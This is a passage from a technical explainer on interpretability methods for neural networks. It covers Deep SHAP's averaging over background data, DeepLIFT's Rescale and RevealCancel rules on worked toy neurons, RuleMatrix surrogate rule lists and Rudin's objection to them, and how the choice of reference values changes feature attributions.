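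The 2017 version used the average of the background data as its reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, where they proved that the right procedure is to explain the prediction against each background example separately and then average the explanations. This works because the value function is an average over the background examples, and the Shapley value of an average equals the average of the Shapley values.

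The order of these operations can change the sign of the answer. Suppose the background for the sickness score is two people, one healthy and one with both symptoms. We want to explain a score of 2 for a patient who also has both symptoms.

| Comparison | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the healthy person | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| With the person who has both symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these two explanations | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
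| With the "average person" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

The average person has half a fever and half a cough. The network gives this imaginary person a score of 5, although nobody in the background scores above 2. Compared with that 5, both symptoms seem to have lowered the patient's score. For a linear model, the last two rows would match.

Current software averages the explanations. According to the SHAP package's documentation, 100 background examples give a good estimate of the expected output and 1,000 give a very good one. Running time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Koenen and Wright's R package uses at most 100 by default.

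The software also determines which DeepLIFT rule most users get. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, this library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. Its version of Deep SHAP, documented in *DeepLiftShap*, applies Rescale once for each background example. The SHAP package's documentation describes its function as an enhanced DeepLIFT without naming a rule, but kundajelab's notes confirm that the function lacks RevealCancel. The SHAP project's introductory notes list the enhancements as background examples and the use of Shapley equations for operations such as maximums, products and divisions. So someone who runs "Deep SHAP" today usually gets an average of Rescale explanations, even though Shrikumar and colleagues designed RevealCancel to be closer to SHAP.

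### One neuron with three inputs

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show the gap:

y = max(0, a + b − c), with a = 1, b = 3, c = 2

The reference is zero for all three inputs, so the output rises from 0 to 2. There are six orders in which to add the inputs:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| a, c, b | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| b, a, c | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| b, c, a | +1 | +3 | −2 |
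| c, a, b | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| c, b, a | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values. The next table compares them with the scores from DeepLIFT's two rules and with LIME's weights, which are fitted to all eight combinations of present and absent inputs.

| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 | 2 |
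| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 1.75 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

A correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are right. Both DeepLIFT rules have local accuracy, since their attributions add up to 2, but Rescale's attributions are the furthest from the Shapley values of any in the table. LIME's weights with a very wide kernel don't add up to 2, but each is within 0.09 of the Shapley value, and overall they are slightly closer than RevealCancel's attributions.

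Rescale goes wrong because it uses only the neuron's starting and final values. The neuron's total and output both go from 0 to 2, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 1, as if there were no ReLU. But when c is added first, it subtracts nothing, because the output is already 0 and can't fall further. The Shapley value accounts for this, so c gets −1.17 instead of −2.

RevealCancel does account for c coming first. However, it combines a and b into one positive group worth +4, so it leaves out the two orders in which c comes between them. In those orders c subtracts 1.5 on average, compared with 1 in the other four. RevealCancel also divides the group's credit in proportion to size, so b gets exactly three times as much as a, when the correct ratio is 2.8.

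In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) describe DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules as sorting a neuron's inputs into groups, calculating exact Shapley values for the groups, and dividing each group's credit proportionally among its inputs. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would give a closer approximation, and one group per input would be exact for that neuron, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

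RevealCancel's result also depends on where it splits the inputs into groups. It splits at zero, so if every input increases the neuron's total, there is only one group and the rule gives the same answer as Rescale. In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues proposed splitting at the inputs' average contribution instead. For example, if a neuron with a bias of −1 computes max(0, a + b − 1), and a = 1 and b = 3, Rescale and RevealCancel both give 0.75 and 2.25. Splitting at the average puts a and b in separate groups and gives the exact Shapley values, 0.5 and 2.5.

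They tested the idea on a ReLU neuron with four inputs and a bias of 100, drawing 100 sets of inputs at random between −1,000 and 1,000. The new split came much closer to the Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than RevealCancel. The test covers one artificial neuron, so it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained network.

### When the approximation is exact

Sarpong and Commey state that Deep SHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed reference. The three-input neuron is a counterexample, at least for the Rescale rule that the software uses. It has one linear layer, one ReLU and one fixed reference, but Rescale gives c a value of −2 instead of the exact −1.17. Chen and colleagues (2022) claim only that the result is exact if every part of the model is linear.

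A ReLU causes no error in Rescale's answer if it never switches. If the three-input neuron is given an added bias of +2, its total is never negative for any combination of inputs, so the neuron behaves like a plain sum and Rescale's answer of 1, 3 and −2 is exactly right. Rescale can also be right when the neuron does switch, as on the sickness score, because the symmetry of the inputs guarantees it there.

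Whether Rescale gives the exact Shapley values can depend on how the network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks, f and g, that give the same output for every input. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but Rescale gives these values only for f. Rescale therefore violates consistency, which requires a feature to have the same attribution in both networks because it adds the same amount to the output in both.

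Even if the Shapley values for every neuron are exact, the values for the network can be wrong, because the chain rule treats a neuron's inputs as separate players even when they come from the same source. In the earlier example, p and q both copy the input x, and the output is max(0, c + p − q), so x has no effect. When c and x are both 1, the exact Shapley values for the last neuron are 5/6 for p and −2/3 for q. The chain rule adds these to give x a value of 1/6, but its true Shapley value is 0.

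### An eight into a three, with LIME and SHAP

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME side by side. They reused Shrikumar and colleagues' digit network and their task of erasing pixels, here to change an 8 into a 3.

Lundberg and Lee compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the original DeepLIFT, and a newer version of DeepLIFT changed to better match Shapley values. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 50,000 samples. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods with better estimates of Shapley values did better at the task.

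The result fits Shrikumar and colleagues' finding that RevealCancel beat Rescale on the same network, but the comparison covered only one pair of digits and 20 images, while the DeepLIFT paper used 1,000 images per conversion. Lundberg and Lee also had LIME score single pixels instead of its usual patches to improve its performance, so the result is weak evidence about LIME as most people use it on images.

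Both versions of DeepLIFT explained the layer before the softmax, while LIME and SHAP explained the network's final output. This probably favoured DeepLIFT, because the test measured log-odds, which depend directly on the earlier layer. An image also has far too many pixels to compute exact Shapley values, so the experiment could not measure how close each method came to them. The result supports RevealCancel as a way to choose pixels, but only indirectly as an approximation of SHAP.

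### Explaining a chain of models

Deep SHAP's chain rule works between whole models as well as between layers. Banks, for example, often use a credit score from another company as an input to their own model. Telling applicants that their credit score counted against them is of limited use if they don't know what went into the score. Kernel SHAP and LIME could explain the whole chain of models, but only by running all the models together, and companies rarely share their models.

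In 2022, Chen and colleagues extended Deep SHAP to chains of linear models, neural networks and decision trees, and called the method G-DeepSHAP. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant's credit score an attribution of +6, and the score is 30 points above that of the person used for comparison. The multiplier is 6/30 = 0.2 per point. The bank sends this result to the credit company, which finds that payment history added 40 points and recent applications took away 10. Multiplying by 0.2 gives +8 and −2, which add up to the original +6. Neither company sees the other's model, but they must cooperate and use the same people for comparison.

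Chen and colleagues tested this on home-loan data with simulated fraud, credit and bank models. They removed the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how much the prediction changed. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best sampling methods, including Kernel SHAP, and much better than LIME. It was several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and about ten times faster than LIME.

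Deep SHAP can compete with Kernel SHAP in such tests because the two make different kinds of error. Kernel SHAP's estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they are noisy when the sample is limited. Deep SHAP has no sampling noise once the user has fixed the background examples, but more computation does not remove its error. In 2019, Chen and colleagues found that Deep SHAP picked out important features slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, and suggested that noise was part of the reason. Such tests measure how well a method ranks features, and a method can rank them well without estimating the Shapley values accurately.

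Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for finding faults in models and identifying scientific leads, especially when a model is too large for exact methods. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using a method with guaranteed properties and running it to completion if feasible, or using a model that people can read directly.

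## RuleMatrix: a list of rules that imitates the network

RuleMatrix imitates the network with a list of IF-THEN rules rather than dividing credit among inputs. It runs the network on many artificial cases and trains the list to put those cases in the same classes as the network does. It then displays the list as a matrix that shows what each rule requires, how many cases it covers and how often its prediction differs from the network's.

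### Reading a rule list

A rule list works from the top down, and the first rule that fits a case decides its class. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give an example learned from the records of the Titanic:

- IF male and adult, THEN the probability of survival is 21%
- ELSE IF third class, 44%
- ELSE IF first class, 96%
- ELSE 88%

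The first rule covers the adult men, so the second applies only to the women and children in third class. Its 44% is therefore not the survival rate of all third-class passengers. Each rule has the unstated condition that none of the rules above it applied, which is easy to miss when reading a rule on its own.

Ming and colleagues come close to the mistake of reading a rule without the ones before it. They imagine a medical student who uses RuleMatrix on a network that detects breast cancer. The third rule labels cells benign if their chromatin score is 1 or less, and the student concludes that checking the chromatin is a quick way to identify benign cells. But the first rule, which takes priority, labels cells malignant if their adhesion score is above 5, whatever their chromatin score.

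### From the network to the list

RuleMatrix needs the network, to run on new inputs, and the data that trained it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Model the data.** For features that are categories, the program counts how often each combination of categories occurs. For features that are numbers, it centres a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve on every real case with the same categories and averages the curves.
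2. **Draw artificial cases.** Sampling from this model amounts to picking a real case, keeping its categories and shifting each of its numbers by a random amount.
3. **Label them.** The program runs the network on each artificial case and records the predicted class. The true classes play no part.
4. **Cut the numbers into intervals.** Rules need conditions such as "glucose above 176", so the program looks for cut points that separate the classes well enough to be worth the extra complexity.
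5. **Mine candidate rules.** An algorithm called FP-Growth lists every combination of conditions that is short enough and fits enough of the cases.
6. **Learn the list.** A learner called Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists chooses some of these candidates and puts them in order.
7. **Filter it.** The display collapses rules that cover few cases or that don't separate the classes clearly. The user can expand them again.

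The artificial cases can be quite unlike the real ones. A standard formula sets the width of the bell curves, and for the diabetes data, with 576 training patients and eight features all treated as numbers, it gives about 0.55 standard deviations. An artificial patient therefore differs from a real one by roughly half the usual spread on every measurement, and the program shifts each measurement independently. However, the artificial cases provide as many labelled patients as the learner needs, and they require the list to match the network on patients outside the training data.

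Researchers had been extracting rules from neural networks for decades before RuleMatrix. Some methods derive rules from the network's weights, which ties them to one type of network. Others, including RuleMatrix, use only the network's inputs and outputs. RuleMatrix's sampling and labelling steps come from TREPAN, a 1995 program that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a decision tree and uses the network as an oracle, meaning that it can run the network on any input to get a class.

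RuleMatrix draws all its cases at the start, while TREPAN adds more as it builds its tree. An ordinary decision tree runs short of data near the bottom because each split divides the cases further. TREPAN avoids this by generating more cases that meet all the conditions above a split. It considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. It always extends the branch with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of cases that reach the branch times the share of those that the tree gets wrong.

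Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and recognizing genes in DNA. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They also predicted the true classes more accurately than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of patients, the tree that imitated it on 81.8%, and a standard decision tree on 71.0%. Imitating a network can therefore produce a more accurate readable model, which a hospital might use in place of the network.

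### How the learner trades length against fit

Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2017) introduced the learner in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*. It searches for the rule list with the highest score. The score is a measure of how well the list fits the labels, multiplied by a term that favours short lists.

The fit part has a factor for each rule, including the default rule at the end. If a rule catches N₁ cases from one class and N₀ from the other, its factor, with the usual settings, is

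N₁! · N₀! / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)!

This value is 1/11 for ten cases that all belong to one class, and 1/2,772 for ten cases split five and five between two classes. A rule that catches a mix of classes therefore greatly lowers the list's score.

The other part, the prior, is a preference the user sets before looking at the data. One setting, λ, is the desired number of rules, and a list of m rules gets a factor proportional to λᵐ / m!. With λ = 3, a list of ten rules gets less than a 250th of the factor for a list of three. A second setting does the same for the number of conditions in each rule. The prior also gives all candidates of the same length equal probability. With 200 candidates, adding a rule divides the score by at least 200, apart from the effect of λ.

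Suppose the default rule catches ten cases, five from each class, and a new rule could pick out the five from one class. The new rule would improve the fit by a factor of 77, which is less than the penalty of 200 for adding it, so the learner leaves it out. With twenty cases, ten from each class, the same rule would improve the fit by a factor of about 32,000, so the learner adds it.

RuleMatrix can draw as many cases as the user wants. Drawing more tends to produce a longer list, because the evidence for a rule grows with the number of cases while the penalty for adding the rule stays the same.

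There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the learner starts from a random list and repeatedly adds, removes or swaps rules. A mathematical bound lets it discard some first rules that can't belong to the best list. By contrast, the usual way of growing a decision tree fixes the top split first and never reconsiders it, so a poor choice there can make the tree longer than necessary.

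### The sickness score as a list of rules

RuleMatrix explains classes, so the sickness score needs a threshold. Say that a patient is urgent if the score is above 3. The scores are 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either symptom alone and 2 with both, and this list reproduces the network's classes exactly:

1. IF fever and cough, THEN not urgent
2. ELSE IF fever, THEN urgent
3. ELSE IF cough, THEN urgent
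4. ELSE not urgent

The first two rules show an interaction between fever and cough that the attributions hide by averaging. A fever makes a patient urgent if there is no cough, but not urgent if there is one. SHAP and DeepLIFT reduce this to a score of +1 for the fever, and LIME reduces it to a score that depends on the kernel width.

If the learner could also use the absence of a symptom as a condition, it would return a shorter list that is just as exact. One such list labels a patient not urgent if both symptoms are present, not urgent if neither is, and urgent otherwise. If the four patients are equally common, a list that first identifies the two urgent patients and then labels everyone else not urgent gets the same score, so the learner picks between them at random. A rule list, like LIME's local surrogates, may be one of several that fit equally well.

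Without the cough rule, the original list would leave patients with only a cough to the last rule, which wrongly classifies them as not urgent. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, fidelity falls to 75%. If only 5% of patients have a cough alone, fidelity is 95%, even though the list is wrong about every one of them. Fidelity therefore depends on the mix of patients as well as on the rules, and it can be high even when the list fails for an entire group.

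The shorter list also makes a cough seem to do nothing except cancel the effect of a fever, because the only remaining rule that includes a cough predicts "not urgent".

### The matrix

Ming and colleagues wanted users to be able to answer four questions: what the model has learned, how certain it is of each thing it has learned, which of those things it used for a given prediction, and where it is likely to fail. They found written rules hard to search because the features and their order vary from rule to rule.

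In the matrix, each row is a rule and each column is a feature, with the most important features on the left. If a rule has a condition on a feature, the cell contains a small histogram of that feature, with a grey box over the range the rule accepts. The user can read down the glucose column to compare the ranges in all the rules. A coloured number at the end of the row gives the rule's class and its probability. That probability describes all the patients the rule covers, so it isn't the network's probability for a particular patient.

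To the left of the matrix, a diagram shows the cases as a stream flowing down the list. At each rule, a branch leaves the stream, with a width proportional to the number of cases the rule catches. This reminds the user that a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has caught.

On the right are separate marks for two kinds of error:

- **Rule against network.** A circled number gives the rule's fidelity on the cases it catches. It is green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. A low number means the rule is a poor description of the network.
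- **Network against truth.** A row of coloured boxes shows the network's predictions for the same cases, with stripes on the wrong ones. Many stripes mean the network itself is unreliable there.

A user who sees an absurd rule should distrust the rule if its fidelity is low, but has reason to distrust the network if the rule's fidelity is high.

The fidelity mark would reveal the missing cough rule in only one of the two situations above. The last rule applies to healthy people and people with only a cough. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the rule matches the network for half of the people it applies to, so its mark is yellow. If 75% of patients are healthy and 5% have only a cough, it matches the network for 75 of every 80, so its mark is green.

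The user can also narrow the data to one group of patients. For a single case, the system highlights the rule that applies and shows the network's prediction. In a test with nine participants, most could read the display correctly after a short tutorial.

### How closely the lists match

Ming and colleagues extracted lists from networks with one, two and four hidden layers on seven public data sets. The figures are percentages of cases on which the list and the network agreed, averaged over ten runs:

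| Data set | One hidden layer | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 |
| Diabetes | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| Adult income | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 |

Adding layers to the network made little difference to fidelity on most of the datasets, but lowered it by seven points on the bank marketing dataset. A deeper network can draw more complicated boundaries between the classes, though it doesn't have to.

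In the diabetes data, 134 of the 192 test patients were healthy. A list with no rules, only the default "healthy", would agree with the network on roughly 70% of patients if the network found diabetes at about the true rate. The rules raise agreement from about 70% to 90%, which is a good result but less impressive than 90% sounds on its own. Ming and colleagues don't give the length of the list behind each figure, so the table doesn't show how long a list people must read for each level of agreement.

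They studied the length of the rule lists separately on three of the data sets, abalone, bank marketing and diabetes, by varying the number of artificial cases from a quarter to eight times the number of training cases. With more artificial cases, fidelity generally rose and the lists became much longer, as expected from the learner's scoring rule. They advise starting with as many artificial cases as real ones and increasing the number until fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. They had checked readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features, and they expect some models to need hundreds of rules.

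### Using the rules to find a weak spot

In the main case study, Ming and colleagues used RuleMatrix to improve the diabetes network. The network had averaged 72.4% accuracy on the test patients over ten training runs. They extracted 22 rules from one trained network, and these rules matched its predictions in 91% of cases.

The first rule predicted diabetes if plasma glucose was above 176. The next four all predicted "healthy" with probabilities above 0.98, and together suggested that women under 32 with a body mass index below 36.5 were at low risk. Ming and colleagues were most concerned about women who had diabetes but whom the network called healthy, so they looked where the rules gave no clear answer:

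| Patients in view | Number | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All training patients | 576 | 79% |
| Over 32, with glucose between 108 and 137 | 74 | 62% |
| Also without a low body mass index or a strong family history | 62 | 56% |

The striped boxes showed that many of the network's errors in the last group were missed cases of diabetes. Ming and colleagues added 31 training cases drawn from this group, equal to half its size, and trained ten new networks. Average test accuracy rose to 75.5%, and the best network scored 78.6%, compared with 74.0% before.

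The rules did draw attention to a group that was not visible in the overall accuracy, but the improvement is less certain. The gain of 3.1 percentage points is about six of the 192 test patients, and accuracy varied by about two points from run to run. Neither set of networks scored far above the 69.8% that always answering "healthy" would have achieved. The comparison of the best networks is even weaker evidence, because picking the best of ten by accuracy on the test patients favours lucky results. Ming and colleagues also did not try repeating 31 randomly chosen patients, which would have shown whether the choice of patients mattered.

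### RuleMatrix beside LIME

LIME and RuleMatrix both run the model on artificial inputs and fit a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read, to the results. LIME fits a new surrogate for each case it explains, using altered copies of that case and giving the most weight to the closest ones. RuleMatrix fits a single rule list to samples from the whole population, all weighted equally. LIME's submodular pick also aims to give an overview of the model, but it produces several separate explanations and no rule for the cases between them. A rule list gives an answer for every possible case, so anyone can check how often it disagrees with the network.

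RuleMatrix gives less detail than LIME about any one patient. LIME focuses on the region around that patient, while the few rules in a list with 91% fidelity may cover people quite unlike her. RuleMatrix doesn't require the user to decide how much weight to give closeness to a case, but the number of samples, the desired list length and the filters all affect which rules appear.

LIME usually explains a probability, while RuleMatrix explains only the class, so RuleMatrix treats a patient with a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. In the sickness example, what the list shows depends on the score at which a patient counts as urgent. If "urgent" meant a score above 1, patients with a fever, a cough or both would be urgent, and the list would be "fever, urgent; cough, urgent; else not urgent". It would not show that a second symptom lowers the score. If "urgent" meant a score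 above 6, nobody would be urgent, and the list would not mention symptoms.

RuleMatrix writes its rules in terms of the network's own input columns, so it suits columns that mean something to the user, such as glucose or age, rather than single pixels. LIME can translate the network's inputs into words or image patches before explaining a prediction.

### Rudin's objection to imitating a black box

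Cynthia Rudin helped develop the learner that RuleMatrix uses, but she designed it to learn rules from real outcomes and use those rules to make the decisions. Letham and colleagues, for example, trained a rule list on the records of 12,586 patients to predict strokes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues against training a second model to explain the first.

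She starts by arguing that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't trust it for any given case.

RuleMatrix partly avoids this difficulty by showing the network's prediction beside the rule for a single case, so a user can see when the two disagree. In the diabetes study, this would flag the 9% or so of patients for whom the list gives a different class from the network, leaving those predictions without an explanation rather than with a false one.

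Rudin thinks another problem is more important, which is that even a near-perfect imitation may use different features from the original. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, to predict whether people will be arrested again. A surrogate might match its predictions well with a rule that predicts another arrest if someone is black, even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, the commercial system for scoring defendants. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it.

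The fidelity marks in RuleMatrix can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose the sickness data had a third column for cough medicine, which the network doesn't use and which every patient with a cough takes and nobody else does. RuleMatrix draws only combinations of categories that occur in the data, so no artificial patient has a cough without the medicine. A list that refers to the medicine instead of the cough would have 100% fidelity, and the learner would have no basis for choosing the list that refers to the cough. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would generate patients with a cough and no medicine, and the network's outputs for them would show that only the cough matters. But a surrogate that has to match the network on these unreal patients has less capacity left to match it on real ones.

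Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a readable model from the start. She argues that, contrary to common belief, such a model is not usually less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Her example is a list of three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

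The diabetes data are the sort of table Rudin has in mind. Testing her argument on them would require comparing the network with a rule list trained on the actual diagnoses, which Ming and colleagues don't do. They justify imitation by saying that readable models rarely match the best performance. TREPAN's results give them some support, since trees that imitated a network beat trees trained directly. But the direct trees came from learners of the early 1990s that never revised an early split, a weakness Rudin's own learner was built to avoid.

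Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to this criticism in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that these explanations only approximate the model, but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. On this view, a doctor needs functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output will change if a measurement changes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also holds that "carefully bounded approximations" can provide real understanding.

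RuleMatrix gives a fidelity figure for each rule, which makes its limits about as clear as a surrogate's can be, so this defence suits it better than it suits most tools. The defence works for a user who wants to know which patients the network will call diabetic, but not for one who wants to know whether the network used race, because a rule list can match the network's answers and still name the wrong feature. It also fails if the inputs change in a new way. If some patients with a cough stopped taking the medicine, the list that relied on the medicine would no longer predict the network's answers.

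### Later tools

Later tools were designed to give the rules more structure, find rare rules, and make sure the rules include the features the model uses.

Bertini, one of the designers of RuleMatrix, worked on a successor called SuRE. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) present it in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*. They argue that a flat list makes it hard to see what happens to all the cases that share a condition. In the sickness list, for example, "fever" appears in two rules with opposite results. SuRE arranges rules in a tree, where "fever" would appear once, with one branch for patients who also have a cough and another for those who don't. Like RuleMatrix, it gives each feature its own column. Readers can understand each rule without remembering which earlier rules didn't apply. Users set each rule's minimum fidelity, minimum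 coverage and maximum length.

This structure seems to reduce fidelity. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on six data sets, each with two models made of many decision trees. Every method could use 80 rules.

| Method | Lowest fidelity | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SuRE's rules | 57% | 93% |
| RuleMatrix | 77% | 97% |
| RuleExplorer | 84% | 97% |

SuRE's rules were less faithful than RuleMatrix's on all twelve models. RuleExplorer's rules were the most faithful, or tied for most faithful, every time, but it had an advantage because it selects rules from the model itself instead of learning new ones. The models each contained between 2,126 and 52,455 rules. RuleExplorer picks 80 that together reproduce most of a model's predictions, and a user who selects one can zoom in on similar rules that aren't shown at first.

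RuleExplorer includes some unusual rules, even if they cover few cases. Bank staff who advised on the design wanted to see these rules because they often expose faults, such as approving a credit card because the applicant has a driving licence. A method that only maximises fidelity gains little by keeping such a rule, just as the sickness list lost little by dropping a rare kind of patient. RuleExplorer also avoids Rudin's objection about features, because the rules it shows are the model's own. A neural network has no such rules, so the user would first have to train a collection of trees to imitate it, and the objection would then apply to the trees.

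*REASONX*, a tool by State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), lets users ask questions about the rules in a decision tree, which can be a surrogate for a network. A question may leave some features open or include background knowledge, such as the fact that a patient's age can't go down. On the sickness score, a user could specify only that a patient has a cough and ask when the result is "not urgent". The answer would be "when there is also a fever". LIME and SHAP can explain only complete cases. State and colleagues stress that the answers are about the tree, and apply to the original model only if the tree's fidelity is high.

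*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, August 2026) describes a method that builds rules from explanations of single predictions. It explains a simple network that classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. For each paper, the method finds a smallest set of words, in the paper and its neighbours, that keeps the network's answer the same no matter which other words are deleted. A decision tree then learns which words in these sets go with which class, and its branches become the rules.

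On four data sets, between 6 and 77 rules agreed with the network on 83.5% to 100% of test items. On one set of papers, 77 rules reached 90.7% agreement, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6%. The rules can only mention words that were needed to guarantee a prediction, so they can't include a word the network ignores. This is the most direct answer so far to the worry about wrong features, although it relies on the network's scores being simply weighted sums of its inputs, which makes it quick to find sets of words that guarantee a prediction.

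However, the fidelity figures aren't comparable with those for RuleMatrix. To apply a rule to a new paper, the method first has to find that paper's sufficient set, which requires the network's answer. The set therefore already contains information about the class the rule is supposed to predict. A RuleMatrix list needs only the patient's measurements, so a doctor could use it to predict the network's answer before running the network.

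## What it means for an input to be absent

LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT all explain a prediction by comparing it with what the model would output if some features were absent. Most models can't run on an input with missing features, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so each tool has to replace an absent feature with another value. The choice of that value can change the size or even the sign of an attribution, even when the model and the patient stay the same.

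Many other methods require the same choice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating feature removal. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

### What each tool puts in the gap

| Tool | Stand-in for an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, text | Nothing: every occurrence of the word disappears |
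| LIME, images | A grey patch |
| LIME, tables | A value from one of the other ranges |
| DeepLIFT | The feature's value in the reference |
| SHAP | The feature's values in the background data, with the outputs averaged |
| RuleMatrix | None needed, because every artificial case is complete |

A text with a few words removed is still a text, though an odd one. A grey patch over part of an image is not entirely neutral, because some objects are grey. A network that recognises elephants might treat the patch as evidence of an elephant.

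One older method, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley regression values, needs no stand-ins because it trains a new model without the feature. This requires a separate model for every set of features, and it doesn't show how the original network uses the feature. A network trained without the fever column might learn to rely more heavily on the cough, so its output would show how well one can predict without knowing about fever.

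### Changing only the reference

So far, the sickness example has compared the patient, who has a fever and a cough and scores 2, with a healthy person who scores 0. SHAP and DeepLIFT both gave each symptom +1. If we instead compare the patient with someone who has only a fever and scores 5, the attributions have to add up to 2 − 5 = −3.

The reference person now has a fever, so SHAP treats an "absent" fever as a fever. Adding the patient's fever therefore doesn't change the score, whether it is added before or after the cough. Adding the cough lowers the score from 5 to 2 in either order, so SHAP assigns 0 to fever and −3 to cough.

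DeepLIFT gives the same result. The ReLU neuron's total input and its output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The cough contributes 5 directly and −8 through the neuron, for a total of −3. The fever doesn't differ from the reference, so it contributes 0 whatever its multiplier.

| Person used as the reference | Reference score | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
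| Fever only | 5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cough only | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rows are all correct. The first explains why the patient scores 2 when a healthy person scores 0, and the second explains why she scores 2 when someone with only a fever scores 5. Fever gets 0 in the second row because both people have one, so it can't account for the difference between their scores. That 0 doesn't mean the network ignores fever, since the cough lowers her score only because she also has a fever.

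The same thing happens when SHAP averages over a group of people. If 90% of the people in the background data are healthy, 5% have only a fever and 5% have only a cough, the patient's fever gets 0.9 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.05 · (−3) = +0.75. If the background data come from a clinic where a third of the patients have only a fever, a third have only a cough and a third have both, her fever gets −1. A hospital that switched its background data from a sample of the general public to a sample of its own patients would reverse the sign without changing the network.

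*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats this freedom as useful because the reference can express what the user wants to know. For example, someone refused a loan can finish a high school diploma but can't become younger. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets no attribution, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to things the applicant might change. But users have to pick a reference and keep it in mind when they read the numbers.

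A reference can also make an explanation miss evidence. With an all-black reference, every black pixel in a picture of a digit gets a score of zero, even those in the gap on the left side of a 3, which are a good reason not to call it an 8.

### Two ways to average

Averaging over background data leaves one more choice, which concerns features that go together. Write x_S for the patient's values of the features that are present. There are two common value functions:

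- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Keep the patient's values for the features in S, fill in the other features from each background case in turn, and average the outputs.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Average the outputs only over cases that share the patient's values for the features in S.

Some papers call the first "marginal" and the second "observational". Both give the same result if the features are independent, because the patient's values for some features then carry no information about the rest. Sarpong and Commey note that when the features are dependent, the two lead to different Shapley values.

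*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both values are equally common. The case to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
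| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ in the third row. The interventional function holds x₂ at 1 and fills in x₁ from the background, where it is 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional function averages over only the cases with x₂ = 1, all of which also have x₁ = 1, so the average output is 1.

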